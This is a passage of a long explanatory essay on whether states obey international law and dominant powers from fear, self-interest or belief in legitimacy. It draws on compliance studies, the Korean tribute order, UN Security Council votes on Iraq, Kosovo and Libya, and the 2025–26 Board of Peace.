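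Cotton and Odongo admit that they can only speculate about motives without explanations from the leaders involved. Some governments asked for their agreements to stay secret. Kelley cites a 2003 *New African* report that Botswana had admitted signing one after days of denials. A government that hides an agreement probably expects others to disapprove of it. Secrecy is therefore good evidence that the court had supporters whose opinion mattered, but much weaker evidence about what the government itself believed.

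The campaign therefore shows that fear of the dominant state did not decide every case. It is less useful for telling belief in the court apart from an interest in pleasing its supporters. Kelley's finding about the rule of law helps somewhat, because governments used to obeying courts at home gave the reason a believer would give. But she relied partly on public explanations, and governments refusing a powerful ally would naturally prefer to cite a legal duty.

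### Breaches of European Union law

The European Union has courts and fines, so fear of punishment can play a larger part there than under most treaties. In *Obstinate and Inefficient* (2010), the political scientist Tanja Börzel and three colleagues tested power, capacity and legitimacy against each other as explanations for breaches of EU law. They found that powerful members broke it most often and that small countries with efficient bureaucracies had the best records. Britain and Germany also complied better than France and Italy, which had similar power but less efficient administrations. Power and capacity together explained breaches best, and legitimacy added little.

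Large EU members have more recorded breaches than small ones, and power seems to have helped them resist enforcement. This is a problem for anyone who expects legitimacy to be strongest in the EU, where members share courts, a parliament and decades of law. Officials might hesitate to pursue a large member, but that would hide some of its breaches, so the true difference between large and small members may be even greater than the recorded one.

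The result is weaker evidence against the view that members accept EU law in general. Researchers can count breaches, but they have no comparable record of compliance with thousands of other rules. Most members could believe that they ought to obey EU law and still differ in how often their ministries miss a deadline. Researchers also learn little from national indicators of legitimacy, such as public support for the EU, about the officials who have to put a directive on water quality into domestic law. The study is therefore more useful for explaining why members differ in how often they break EU law than for explaining why they all obey most of it.

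### An experiment with international officials

Researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random, but they can assign descriptions of organizations to people. Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, a working paper, did this with staff from 35 bodies, including the IMF, the World Trade Organization and NATO. Each official read about an imaginary organization and then judged to what extent its members would comply with its rules. The researchers varied four features at random, which produced 16 versions:

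- Staff experts produced its knowledge alone or together with outside experts.
- It relied on members' own reports about their compliance, or it also used other sources and its own inspections.
- It could only name and shame members that broke its rules, or it could impose economic sanctions on them.
- A few powerful members dominated its decisions, or all members could take part.

The last feature was meant to represent legitimacy. The researchers scored the answers of 978 officials as −2 for "not comply", −1 for "barely comply", 0 for "don't know", 1 for "comply" and 2 for "fully comply". Economic sanctions raised the average score by 0.17 and open decision-making raised it by 0.145. The effects of inspections and outside experts were smaller, and the researchers could not distinguish them from zero.

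These differences are small. An increase of 0.17 is equivalent to about one official in twelve changing their answer from "barely comply" to "comply". The four features together accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the answers. The estimates for sanctions and open decision-making are too imprecise to show which mattered more. When the researchers left out the "don't know" answers, the evidence for open decision-making weakened and fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance in the simplest model.

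Random assignment solves the selection problem that troubled the Article VIII studies, because no country chose its own version of the organization. But the experiment measured only expected compliance, since the officials were predicting how unnamed governments would treat a hypothetical organization. If people who work for international organizations commonly think that fair procedures make states obey, the results would reflect that opinion whether or not it is correct. These officials work with governments every day and may well be right, but they do not decide whether states comply. Only 8.4 per cent of the officials invited took part.

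The experiment also cannot show that fair procedures work through belief. Tokhi and colleagues conclude that legitimacy, understood as fair procedures, leads to compliance. But a state that helps make a rule can also shape it to suit itself, and would then have less reason to break it. An official who expected states to follow their interests would give the same answer as one who expected them to respect a fair decision. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to describe rules that had the same costs and benefits but were adopted by different procedures.

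### What former American officials remember

In *State Compliance with International Law*, a chapter of a book on the US State Department, Moremen (2024) asked former officials what had influenced compliance. Almost all of them thought international law constrains states at least to some extent. As a factor in favour of compliance, they mentioned reputation most often, followed by an interest in a stable legal system, then reciprocity or the fear of retaliation, and then ethical considerations, including respect for the rule of law. They less often mentioned a country's history and culture, and the benefits of belonging to particular agreements. The main factor against compliance was the interest of the state.

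Moremen interprets the position of ethics in this ranking as support for theories that give moral beliefs a role. Former officials may speak more freely than serving ones, but they still have reputations to protect, and Hurd's warning about stated reasons applies to them too. How often people mention a factor also doesn't show how much it influenced a decision.

Their description of how governments decide is more informative. Many of the former officials thought that governments decide whether to comply by weighing advantages and disadvantages, with international law as one consideration among several. In Hurd's terms, a state behaves this way when it has not internalized a rule. But officials may mostly remember the difficult cases, because when a government follows a rule without discussing it, nobody at the State Department has a decision to recall. The United States also has less reason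 than almost any other country to fear punishment, so its officials are a poor guide to what officials in a weaker government feel when it is threatened.

### Which tests separate the motives

These studies are much better at ruling out fear as the only motive than at separating belief from self-interest. Governments often complied with the IMF's Article VIII although the IMF rarely punished anyone, and several African governments kept their commitment to the International Criminal Court even though they lost American aid. In both cases, other governments or investors could see what the state did and might reward it for complying, so a government that cared only about its reputation would often have acted the same way as one that believed in the rule.

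Changes in incentives can help researchers tell these motives apart. If the benefit of complying falls moderately and a government that is able to comply starts to break the rule, it had probably been complying out of calculation. Simmons's finding on interest rates is the clearest example, and it favours self-interest. If the government keeps complying, the result is harder to interpret, because the remaining benefits may still be large enough to motivate it.

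Secrecy provides a sharper test, because it removes concern for reputation as a motive for complying. Researchers can apply it when later evidence reveals a breach that was hard to detect at the time. The interwar navies that secretly built oversized cruisers failed this test. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. That breach probably began with factories rather than a government decision, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders believed about the protocol.

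Researchers will find it easier to show that a state did not believe in a rule than that it did, because hidden breaches leave evidence that somebody may eventually find, while a government that could have cheated in secret but never considered it leaves almost none. The best evidence of belief would be an internal record in which officials agreed that a breach would benefit the state and go unnoticed, but rejected it because they thought it was wrong.

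## Whether fair procedures, good results or shared identity make rule acceptable

Scholars give three main explanations for what might lead officials to think a rule is right. People may accept a ruler because it decides fairly, because it delivers results they want, or because they share its values or identity. Each explanation implies different advice for a dominant state. If fairness matters most, the state should consult other governments before it acts. If results matter most, it can decide alone as long as it keeps trade open and its allies safe. If identity matters most, it may be able to do little to win acceptance from countries that see themselves as a different kind of society.

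### Tyler's research on fair treatment

The best-known evidence that fairness makes rule acceptable comes from a telephone survey of 1,575 people in Chicago, which the psychologist Tom Tyler reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Tyler asked how often people broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. He also asked how likely they thought they were to be caught and whether they felt obliged to obey the police and the courts.

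People who felt obliged to obey the law reported breaking it less often, and this feeling predicted their behaviour better than fear of getting caught did. Those who had dealt with the police or a court cared whether they had won or lost, but their opinion of the authorities depended more on whether officials had been neutral and polite and had let them explain themselves.

Interviewing people twice is better than interviewing them once, but it does not establish cause. Someone who already respects the police may see an ordinary traffic stop as fair and may also be less inclined to speed. In a 2017 review of the field, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep found that people who think the police treat them fairly tend to regard the police as legitimate and to obey the law, but that researchers had not shown that these links are causal.

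Experiments have given mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, officers at randomly chosen roadside breath tests followed a script, explaining the test and inviting drivers' views. Those drivers thought better of the police afterwards. In a similar trial in Scotland, drivers became less satisfied, possibly because the trial had irritated the officers. In three American cities, David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) gave some officers a week of training in fair treatment. Recorded crime fell by 14 per cent in the areas they patrolled, compared with areas where other officers worked, but residents did not rate the police as more legitimate. If the training reduced crime, it apparently did so without the change in belief that Tyler's theory requires.

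Governments also differ from drivers at a roadside. They deal with each other through professionals who can usually work out what their government stands to lose from a decision, so courtesy may matter less.

### Experiments with international organizations

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, compared procedures and results as sources of legitimacy. They surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Some participants read a one-sentence description of an international organization, for example that the United Nations holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in the organization from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading a description.

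The researchers tested three qualities, each in one version about procedure and one about results. "Technocratic" here means efficient or effective. The table gives the increase in average confidence compared with the control group.

| Quality | Procedure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Open decision-making: 0.425 | Good effects on democracy within countries: 0.528 |
| Technocratic | Efficient decision-making: 0.460 | Solving problems: 0.368 |
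| Fair | Equal say in decisions: 0.256 | Equal sharing of benefits: 0.383 |

All six descriptions raised confidence. The average increase was 0.38 for procedure and 0.43 for results, so neither was clearly more important. About half a point is a modest effect, but Dellmuth and colleagues note that it is similar to the difference in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. They also expect real-world effects to be larger, because people usually hear about an organization more than once.

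The effects varied between policy areas. For the IMF, every description except the one about equal say had a detectable effect. For the UN's work on military conflict, only the two democratic descriptions did, and for its work on climate change, none did. Each of these comparisons used fewer answers than the combined analysis, so small effects were harder to detect.

The control group read nothing, so any favorable text about the organization might have produced some of the increase. The experiment also measured confidence, which is not quite the same as legitimacy. A person can be confident that the IMF will respond quickly to a crisis without thinking that governments ought to obey it.

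An equal say had the smallest effect of the six, which is surprising if fair procedure makes rule acceptable. But Tyler's respondents were judging how officials had treated them personally, while these participants read about voting arrangements between governments. The descriptions were also all favourable, and people tend to react more strongly to bad news, so an organization might lose more from favouring powerful states than it gains from treating all states equally. Earlier research by Tana Johnson, which Dellmuth and colleagues cite, is consistent with this. She found that organizations lost perceived legitimacy when they gave major states such as the United States and Russia a special say.

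### Why elites believe more than citizens

The officials who decide whether a state complies are rarely typical of its population. For *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (2022), Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues asked citizens and elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States parallel questions about six organizations, including the UN, the IMF and the World Health Organization. The elites held prominent positions in government bureaucracies, political parties, business, the media, research and civil society.

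Elites had more confidence than citizens in all six international organizations. The gap appeared for every type of elite and in every country except the Philippines. *Global Legitimacy Crises*, by Sommerer, Agné and colleagues, summarizes the explanation from a companion book by the same research programme. Elites and citizens differ in social and economic position, political values, identity and trust in institutions, and elites tend to have more of the characteristics associated with confidence in international organizations. For example, people with valuable skills are more likely to gain from open markets, and people who identify with the world as a whole are less likely to see an international body as a threat to their nation.

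These associations do not prove that the characteristics create the confidence. If the characteristics do create it, an organization can close only part of the gap by reforming its procedures, because it cannot change how rich its critics are or which community they identify with.

Public confidence in international organizations does not seem to be collapsing. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance*, found that citizens' beliefs vary across countries, organizations and time, but have not generally declined over the long term. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025), in *Public opinion and international organizations*, describe newer research by Koru and Mutz, who surveyed the same Americans five times. Support for four organizations did not fall overall, but the gap between Republicans and Democrats widened.

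Koru and Mutz also found that Americans seldom distinguish between international organizations. Republicans thought invented organizations were more liberal when they were described as international rather than national, whatever the organizations did. This is hard to explain by procedures or results, because an invented organization has neither. People probably respond to information about how an organization works when a researcher provides it, as in the 2019 experiment, but without it they rely on identity and party loyalty.

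### When a powerful state leads an organization

A 2025 experiment by Arias and Hulvey, which Dellmuth and Tallberg also describe, tests the effect of a dominant state more directly. Reading about China holding leadership positions in the UN lowered the UN's perceived legitimacy among participants in both Brazil and France. American leadership had a weaker negative effect. Reading about China's leadership also made China seem a more responsible power in France, where people were more sceptical of it to begin with, but not in Brazil. A powerful state can therefore improve its own reputation by leading an organization while harming the organization's reputation.

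*Authoritarian States and the Architecture of Global Governance* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, seems to contradict this. In its experiments in the Philippines and Australia, people still regarded international law as legitimate when only authoritarian states endorsed it. Leading an organization may give a state power over how others apply a rule, but endorsing the rule does not. If people mainly fear that a great power will capture an institution, as Arias and Hulvey's findings suggest, both results make sense.

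Most of this research may not carry over to a single ruling state. The 2019 experiment, the comparison of elites and citizens, the American panel and the study in which international officials expected open decision-making to improve compliance slightly were all about international organizations. Governments join these organizations by treaty, usually have a vote in them and can often leave. A dominant state answers to its own citizens, and foreigners cannot vote its government out. It can consult them and keep its promises, but it can't offer them an equal say without giving up some of its dominance. Good results might carry over more easily, since a country can value protection whether an alliance or a single state provides it. But protection would also give the country a self-interested reason to obey.

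### Whether China's values limit its appeal

Allan, Vucetic and Hopf (2018) argue in *The Distribution of Identity and the Future of International Order* that a dominant state needs an ideology to justify its lead, and that this ideology must fit how both elites and ordinary people in other major countries see their own nations. Ordinary people's views matter because leaders will find it hard to follow a foreign state whose ideals their public rejects.

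Three scholars mapped national identity in nine great powers, using a research project on how each country described itself in 2010. The project's researchers read material such as leaders' speeches, newspapers, school textbooks and popular novels, and recorded what each presented as typical of the nation. In *The prospects for Chinese leadership in an age of upheaval*, a summary for The Conversation, the three scholars reported that seven of the nine powers saw democracy as central to their identity. They concluded that China was unlikely to become the dominant state in the near term because, in their view, its many partnerships rested on trade rather than shared values, and building a shared outlook would probably take decades.

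Hopf's lecture *The Rise of China and Its Regional Hegemonic Prospects* extended the analysis to China's neighbours. Russia was the only great power whose identity fitted China's "authoritarian capitalism". Most neighbours' identities did not fit it either, but those of Cambodia, Laos and Singapore were closer to China's, and these states were more likely to accommodate its rise.

It is plausible that countries accept a dominant state's lead more readily when their identities are compatible with its own, but mapping identities does not test this theory. A test would need to compare them with other countries under similar pressure and with similar benefits. Some American cases fit the theory poorly. South Korea followed the United States through decades of South Korean dictatorship, and democratic India kept its distance for most of the Cold War. South Korea's dependence on American protection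 can explain its conduct without reference to identity.

National identities can also change, partly in response to a rising power. *The productive power of rising China and national identities*, which studies South Korea and Thailand, finds that China's rise had little effect on how policymakers in either country talk. They spoke of kinship and historical ties with China mostly when it was useful. The public in both countries had become more accepting of authoritarian values, and the article suggests that China's rise may have contributed. Domestic politics could also explain that shift, particularly in Thailand, where the army seized power in 2014.

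### Why Korea deferred to China

The closest historical case of Chinese leadership is the tribute order, in which neighbouring rulers sent envoys and gifts to the Chinese emperor and acknowledged his higher rank. In return, the emperor confirmed them as kings and allowed trade. Korea was the most regular participant under the Ming dynasty (1368 to 1644) and the Qing dynasty that replaced it, though historians and political scientists disagree about why Korea took part so regularly.

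David Kang, in *East Asia Before the West* (2010), argued that China and its closest neighbours shared a Confucian view of the world in which it was proper for states to be ranked. He counted only two large wars between China and Korea, Vietnam or Japan from 1368 to 1841. But the order was peaceful only while the ranking was settled. According to a review of the book from the USC US-China Institute, the tribute system had no way to recognize a change in relative power except war. The Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, invaded Korea in 1627 and 1637 to make it change sides.

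On a second view, Korea deferred out of prudence. Larsen (2013), in *Comforting fictions*, argues that talk of Confucian benevolence disguised unequal and coercive relations. *Explaining the Tribute System* (2016) makes a broader case from an earlier period, when China was weaker. Between 960 and 1125, China's Song dynasty and the neighbouring Liao empire were about equally strong and treated each other as formal equals. After 1127, the weakened Song became a vassal of the Jin, another northern power. If Confucian culture had determined rank, the Song should have remained at the top. The case shows convincingly that rank followed power, but not whether lower-ranking states thought their position was right.

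The political scientist Ji-Young Lee offers a third explanation, that rulers deferred to China when it strengthened them at home. *The Making of Ming Hegemony* (2016) examines two departures from the usual pattern in the early Ming period, when Korea challenged China while Japan accepted China's lead. Japan was much harder for China to reach than Korea and culturally more distant, so neither power nor culture explains why Japan was more compliant. Lee traces both decisions to struggles between domestic rivals. The Japanese shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu, for instance, accepted the title "King of Japan" from the Ming while he was consolidating his own authority.

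Korea's behaviour after the Manchu invasions helps distinguish between the three explanations. Its king surrendered in 1637, and Korea then sent tribute to the Qing as it had to the Ming. In private, many Korean scholars regarded the Qing as barbarians and kept dating their writings by the reign of the last Ming emperor. In 1704, sixty years after the Ming fell, the Korean king built an altar in his palace grounds to honour the Ming emperor who had sent troops to help Korea against Japan in the 1590s.

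Prudence explains why Korea paid tribute to the Qing, but it doesn't explain why Koreans built an altar to the Ming. The Ming could no longer reward or punish anyone, and the altar would have displeased the Qing if they had learned of it. The altar is therefore strong evidence that some Koreans sincerely believed in the Ming emperor's right to their loyalty, although gratitude for the troops the Ming had sent may have played a part.

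The altar also fits Lee's explanation. The king's ancestor had taken the throne in a 1623 coup, whose plotters accused the previous king of betraying the Ming. Honouring the Ming therefore supported the family's claim to rule. But it could do so only if other influential Koreans thought loyalty to the Ming was right, so although Lee's account may explain why a particular king deferred, it still depends on their belief.

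### Inferring legitimacy from a stable order

The tribute missions alone would have given an observer little reason to think that Koreans regarded the Ming and the Qing differently. Goodhart (2021) warns in *Perils of Legitimacy* that research on dominant states often relies on this kind of evidence. Scholars treat an order as legitimate if other states consent to it, and say it has lost legitimacy if they rebel. Using legitimacy to explain the consent or rebellion is then circular, because the scholars have no separate evidence of what anyone believed.

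A related mistake is to study only orders that lasted. Suppose six of eight long-lived empires shared a culture with their subjects, and so did nine of twelve short-lived ones. The proportion is 75 per cent in both groups, so shared culture made no visible difference to how long the empires lasted. A historian who examined only the long-lived empires might conclude that shared culture held them together.

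Stability is an unreliable guide to legitimacy even for modern organizations, where evidence of discontent is easier to find. Sommerer and colleagues looked for public challenges to 32 international organizations to identify legitimacy crises. They report that organizations more often than not became stronger after such a crisis. Judging legitimacy by an organization's later strength would therefore have missed many of these crises.

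Goodhart proposes studying how rulers try to legitimate their rule instead. A dominant state can claim to solve problems better than others would, appeal to a shared identity or promote an ideology. Historians can observe these choices without guessing at anyone's beliefs, then check what happened to the international order. Goodhart expects each claim to have a drawback. A state that solves common problems with uniform policies will provoke countries that wanted different ones, and an order based on a shared identity will struggle to expand peacefully among people who do not share it.

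This avoids the circular argument, but it shifts attention from the subjects to the ruler. The Qing performed many of the same ceremonies for Korean envoys as the Ming had, but Koreans apparently accepted only the Ming's claim. Historians could learn this only from records that Koreans had not written for the Qing to read.

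## Whether the UN Security Council can make a powerful state's actions acceptable

A dominant state that cannot offer other states an equal say can still ask an institution they already respect to approve its actions. The obvious choice is the UN Security Council. It has five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. The UN Charter lets states use force only in self-defence or with the Council's authorization.

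Claude (1966), in *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations*, observed that governments had come to use the UN as a dispenser of "politically significant approval and disapproval" of what states claim and do, a practice he called collective legitimization. The judgment is political because governments with their own interests cast the votes, not judges. A state can therefore win approval for a legally doubtful action or fail to win it for a legally sound one.

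A state strong enough to act alone still has practical reasons to ask the Security Council for approval. Even if it can win a war by itself, it may want other countries to supply bases, share the cost and help run the defeated country afterwards. Their leaders may be willing to help but afraid of their own voters, and a Council resolution gives them a reason they can defend in public. But the state has to wait for a decision, may have to accept limits on its aims, and can look worse if it asks and fails than if it had never asked.

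### The two wars against Iraq

The United States led one war against Iraq with the Council's approval and another without it.

| | 1991 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote on using force | 12 in favour, 2 against (Cuba and Yemen), China abstaining | No vote, because the sponsors withdrew their draft |
| Countries that sent forces to the main campaign | More than 30 | Chiefly the United States, Britain, Australia and Poland |
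| Who paid | Other governments covered about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost | The United States paid almost everything |
| Bases | Saudi Arabia and Turkey let American aircraft attack from their territory | Turkey refused to admit ground troops, and Saudi Arabia publicly refused to let attacks start from its bases |

In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and warned of "serious consequences". The United States, Britain and Spain then sought another resolution to clear the way for war. They gave up in March 2003, when France was threatening a veto and they were well short of the nine votes they needed.

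Turkey's refusal was the most damaging. The United States wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to open a northern front, and offered billions of dollars in grants and loans. The Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour on 1 March, but 19 abstentions left the motion just short of the majority it needed. President Ahmet Necdet Sezer had argued that the constitution required international legitimacy, meaning a further Council resolution. But most Turks opposed the war in any case, and many remembered how much trade Turkey had lost after 1991. Less than three weeks later, parliament opened Turkish airspace to American aircraft, although the Council had not passed a further resolution.

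India gave the same reason for keeping its soldiers at home. In July 2003 it declined an American request for a division to help occupy Iraq, and said it would consider sending troops under an explicit UN mandate. The Council authorized a multinational force in October, but India still sent nobody. The government may have changed its mind because the violence in Iraq had grown worse, or the missing mandate may have been a polite excuse. Morse and Pratt (2025) note in *Smoke and Mirrors* that 14 countries had withdrawn their troops from Iraq by early 2005, so the Council's belated approval evidently did not persuade them to stay.

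The wars differed in much more than the vote. In 1990 Iraq had invaded and annexed a UN member, and the coalition set out to reverse this. In 2003 Iraq had not attacked anyone, many governments doubted that it still had banned weapons, and the United States meant to overthrow its government. Most countries would probably have preferred the first war to the second even if the Council had never existed. The Council's members were expressing the same preference, so the comparison has a selection effect like the one in the studies of Article VIII.

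The payments for the 1991 Gulf War are a good example. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait supplied about three-fifths of the foreign money, and they were paying for their own survival. Saudi Arabia had invited American troops in August 1990, more than three months before the Council authorized force. The Council's approval is more likely to have mattered to Japan and Germany, which together paid over $16 billion although Iraq did not threaten either. But both relied on American protection, and members of Congress were complaining that they did too little.

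American pressure also helped produce the 1990 vote. After Yemen voted against the resolution, an American official told its ambassador that it was the most expensive vote he would ever cast, and the United States cut off about $70 million in aid. In 2003, however, Council members Chile and Mexico refused to support the war even though they depended heavily on trade with the United States. If the United States could always buy the Council's approval, other countries could infer from it only that the United States was rich.

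### Symbol, limit or signal

Scholars who think the Council's approval matters disagree about why. Hurd argues that states value it as a symbol because they regard the Council as legitimate. According to Wong's review of *After Anarchy*, one of Hurd's examples is Russia, which sought the Council's approval for military operations and called them peacekeeping even when they clearly were not. Wong suggests that the audience for such claims may respect peacekeeping itself, which has become normal practice since the Second World War, rather than the Council.

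The political scientist Erik Voeten argued in 2005 that governments and citizens want the Council to reassure them about a war's political consequences, and seldom want its opinion on whether the war is right. In his account, Council decisions mark an agreed limit on American power. When the Council refuses to approve, other states learn that the United States has exceeded that limit and that they should defend it together.

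A simple example shows why states would need such a marker. Suppose two states would each save 5 units by stopping a dominant state from overstepping. Resisting costs each of them 2, and it works only if both do it. A state that resists therefore gains 3 if the other joins and loses 2 if it does not. If p is the chance that the other will join, resisting is worthwhile when

3p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 0, or p ≥ 0.4.

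In a simple example, two states each gain 3 if both resist a powerful state, but a state that resists alone loses 2. If each state puts the chance that the other will resist at 0.3, its expected result from resisting is 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5, so both stay quiet, although they would gain by acting together. If a failed vote in the Council raises that chance to 0.6, the expected result is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, and both resist. A vote of approval would lower the chance and keep them quiet.

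Another political scientist, Alexander Thompson, thinks approval works by conveying information. Foreign governments worry about what a powerful state will do next. The Council's conditions would hinder a state planning further conquests much more than one with limited aims, so accepting them is a sign of benign aims. Foreign publics know less about the details and rely on the vote to judge the action. Approval reassures them because the Council includes the powerful state's rivals, who would have objected to a purely selfish plan.

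In 1991 the United States stopped after driving Iraq out of Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have exceeded the UN's mandate. The mandate was not his only reason, since he also expected his Arab partners to desert the coalition if he went on to Baghdad.

Only Hurd's explanation involves legitimacy. In the other two, purely self-interested states use the Council to predict what others will do, and its approval would be just as useful even if nobody thought the Council deserved obedience.

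NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 fits Voeten's account best. NATO did not ask the Council to authorize the bombing because Russia and China would have refused, yet none of its 19 members blocked the campaign. The Council voted 12 to 3 against a Russian proposal to condemn the war, which showed how few countries were ready to resist. Hurd could reply that NATO governments defended the bombing by citing earlier Council resolutions and obtained a Council mandate for the peacekeeping force that followed. They evidently valued the Council's symbolic approval but did not think they needed it before acting.

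### Whether approval changes opinions

The political scientists Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter (2004) studied how Americans reacted to their country's military disputes after 1945. They found that the president's approval rating rose by as much as nine points more when the Security Council supported the action. This difference may overstate the effect of the Council's support, because presidents may find it easier to get that support for actions that are already popular.

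Experiments avoid the problem by describing the same imaginary war to everyone and varying whether an international organization has endorsed it. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), Joseph Grieco and three colleagues found that endorsement raised Americans' support, mainly among people who lacked confidence in the president but valued American membership of international institutions. Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda (2015) found that the Council's authorization also raised Japanese support for American military action. The American result fits Thompson's explanation, since people who already trust the president have less need for a second opinion. But respect for the institutions also mattered, as Hurd would expect.

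Morse and Pratt tested the opposite case, in which the UN criticizes a government. Their experiment, published in the *American Political Science Review*, involved about 2,800 Americans and 285 government officials from nine countries. Participants imagined reports that a foreign country's troops may have invaded a neighbour, and in a second scenario that a government was imprisoning its opponents. For the invasion, they read one of four responses from the accused government, assigned at random:

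- It declined to comment.
- It denied involvement and blamed separatists.
- It admitted the attack but called the traditional rules against force obsolete.
- It admitted the attack but claimed to be defending itself against countries that harbour terrorists.

Some participants then read a rebuttal from a UN expert body. All of them rated their support for four penalties, including economic sanctions.

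Across both scenarios, a denial lowered Americans' support for punishment by 0.16 on the researchers' scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. An appeal to special circumstances, such as self-defence, lowered it by 0.28. Attacking the rules had no clear effect. The UN's rebuttal cancelled the effect of a denial but only part of the effect of an appeal to special circumstances.

People therefore seem to trust the UN more about what happened than about whether it was justified, which favours Thompson's explanation over Hurd's. Morse and Pratt also told some of the Americans that critics had accused the UN of bias, and this made no clear difference to its influence. If the UN's influence depended on its legitimacy, hearing this should have weakened it, though a single sentence may not change anyone's opinion of the UN. The experiment also provides only indirect evidence about the Security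 Council, because the rebuttals came from experts and concerned condemnation rather than approval.

Only about 2 per cent of the officials contacted took part, and they responded much as the public did. Appeals to special circumstances worked on officials from the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia but had no clear effect on those from India, Pakistan, South Africa, Nigeria and the Philippines. The sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this difference. If the difference is real, a claim of self-defence that satisfies America's closest allies may fail to persuade much of the rest of the world.

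### The sanctions on Libya

States can also stop accepting a Council decision years after the vote. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. American and British prosecutors charged two Libyans in 1991, and their governments demanded that Libya hand them over. In March 1992 the Council ordered Libya to cooperate and banned arms sales and air travel to the country. Ten members voted in favour and five abstained. In 1993 the Council also froze some Libyan assets and restricted sales of oil equipment, but it never banned Libya's oil exports, on which several European countries relied.

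Libya used international law to defend its position. It argued that a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft allowed it to try its own citizens, and it took the dispute to the International Court of Justice. It also offered to send the suspects to a neutral court, claiming that years of publicity had made a fair trial impossible in Scotland or the United States. The sponsors of the sanctions answered that terrorism threatened international peace and that every UN member had to obey the Council. Both sides appealed to the rule of law and to respect for international institutions, and each accused the other of violating them.

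In his study of the dispute, Hurd emphasizes that Libya used the principles of the states punishing it. Muammar Gaddafi's government had shown little concern for fair trials at home, but other governments could find its argument persuasive, or useful, without trusting Libya's sincerity.

In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity announced that its 53 members would stop observing the flight ban in September unless the United States and Britain agreed to a trial in a neutral country. It exempted religious and humanitarian flights from the ban immediately. Several African presidents flew to Libya without the Council's permission. In August the United States and Britain dropped their demand for a trial in one of their own countries and offered to hold it in the Netherlands under Scottish law. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions. The court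 convicted one man and acquitted the other. The Council lifted the sanctions for good in September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the victims' families.

Wong was not convinced that Libya's arguments ended the sanctions, because sanctions tend to weaken over time anyway. But when sanctions weaken, traders and officials usually evade them quietly. The African governments announced their defiance together, gave legal reasons for it, and set a condition and a date, which is hard to explain by the usual weakening alone. Their motives were probably mixed, since Gaddafi had given money to many of them. The timing of the American and British offer suggests that the announcement hastened it, but the victims' families also wanted a trial, and in February 1998 the International Court of Justice had decided that it could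 hear Libya's case.

The African governments accused the Council of misusing its right to impose sanctions, without denying that it had that right, and this made it harder for the sponsors to dismiss them as lawless. The sponsors also had good reason to compromise. Open defiance by more than a quarter of the UN's members would have shown that states could ignore the Council without consequences, and the United States and Britain wanted to use the Council again. Hurd can describe the compromise as an attempt to save the Council's legitimacy. Voeten's logic predicts the same compromise even if no government believes the Council is legitimate, because each government finds defiance safer once it expects others to defy the Council too.

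### Resolution 2803 and the Board of Peace

On 17 November 2025, five weeks into a ceasefire in Gaza, the Council endorsed an American plan to end the war there. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025), the resolution welcomed a Board of Peace to oversee the territory and authorized the Board and participating states to set up a temporary International Stabilization Force. The authorization lasts until 31 December 2027, and the Council asked the Board for a written report every six months. Thirteen members voted in favour, and Russia and China abstained.

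The American representative said his government wanted the resolution to give countries a framework for contributing troops and financial institutions a way to channel investment into Gaza. Several members supported it despite misgivings. Pakistan wanted a clear path to Palestinian statehood, and Panama's representative said that the perfect was the enemy of the good. China called the text vague, and Russia warned that it should not become a "fig leaf" for American and Israeli experiments, but neither used its veto. The vote showed that no major power would block the plan, which is the reassurance Voeten describes, but not that they all thought the plan was right.

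In January 2026 the United States invited about 50 countries to join the Board and sent them a charter. *Full text* (Magid) reproduces the charter and notes that it does not mention Gaza. The charter names Donald Trump as chairman, with no fixed term. He decides which countries to invite, every decision by the members needs his approval, and he has the final word on what the charter means. Members serve for up to three years unless they pay more than $1 billion in the first year. *The Charter of the Board of Peace* (Moitra, 2026) contrasts the charter's broad ambitions with the "international transitional body" for Gaza that the Council had authorized.

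*Countries React to Invitations to Join the Board of Peace* (2026), an analysis by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, reports that nineteen countries signed the Board of Peace's charter at Davos on 22 January. It found that governments joined mainly to build or confirm good relations with Trump, or because they feared losing American aid. Others, including Egypt and Qatar, were already involved in the peace process. None of these reasons suggests that the governments thought the Board had a right to be obeyed.

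The governments that declined were more likely to appeal to principle. Greece objected that the charter was incompatible with the Council's resolution. PBS's *Divisions emerge among Western European nations over Trump's Board of Peace* reported that France supported the plan for Gaza but feared that the Board might replace the UN. Portugal and the leaders of the European Union were willing to work with the Board if it kept to the Council's mandate. Some had other reasons too. Britain did not want to join a body that might include Vladimir Putin. Analysts at OSW, another Polish research institute, thought that France and Germany might also see joining as declaring themselves subordinate to Washington, though neither said so openly.

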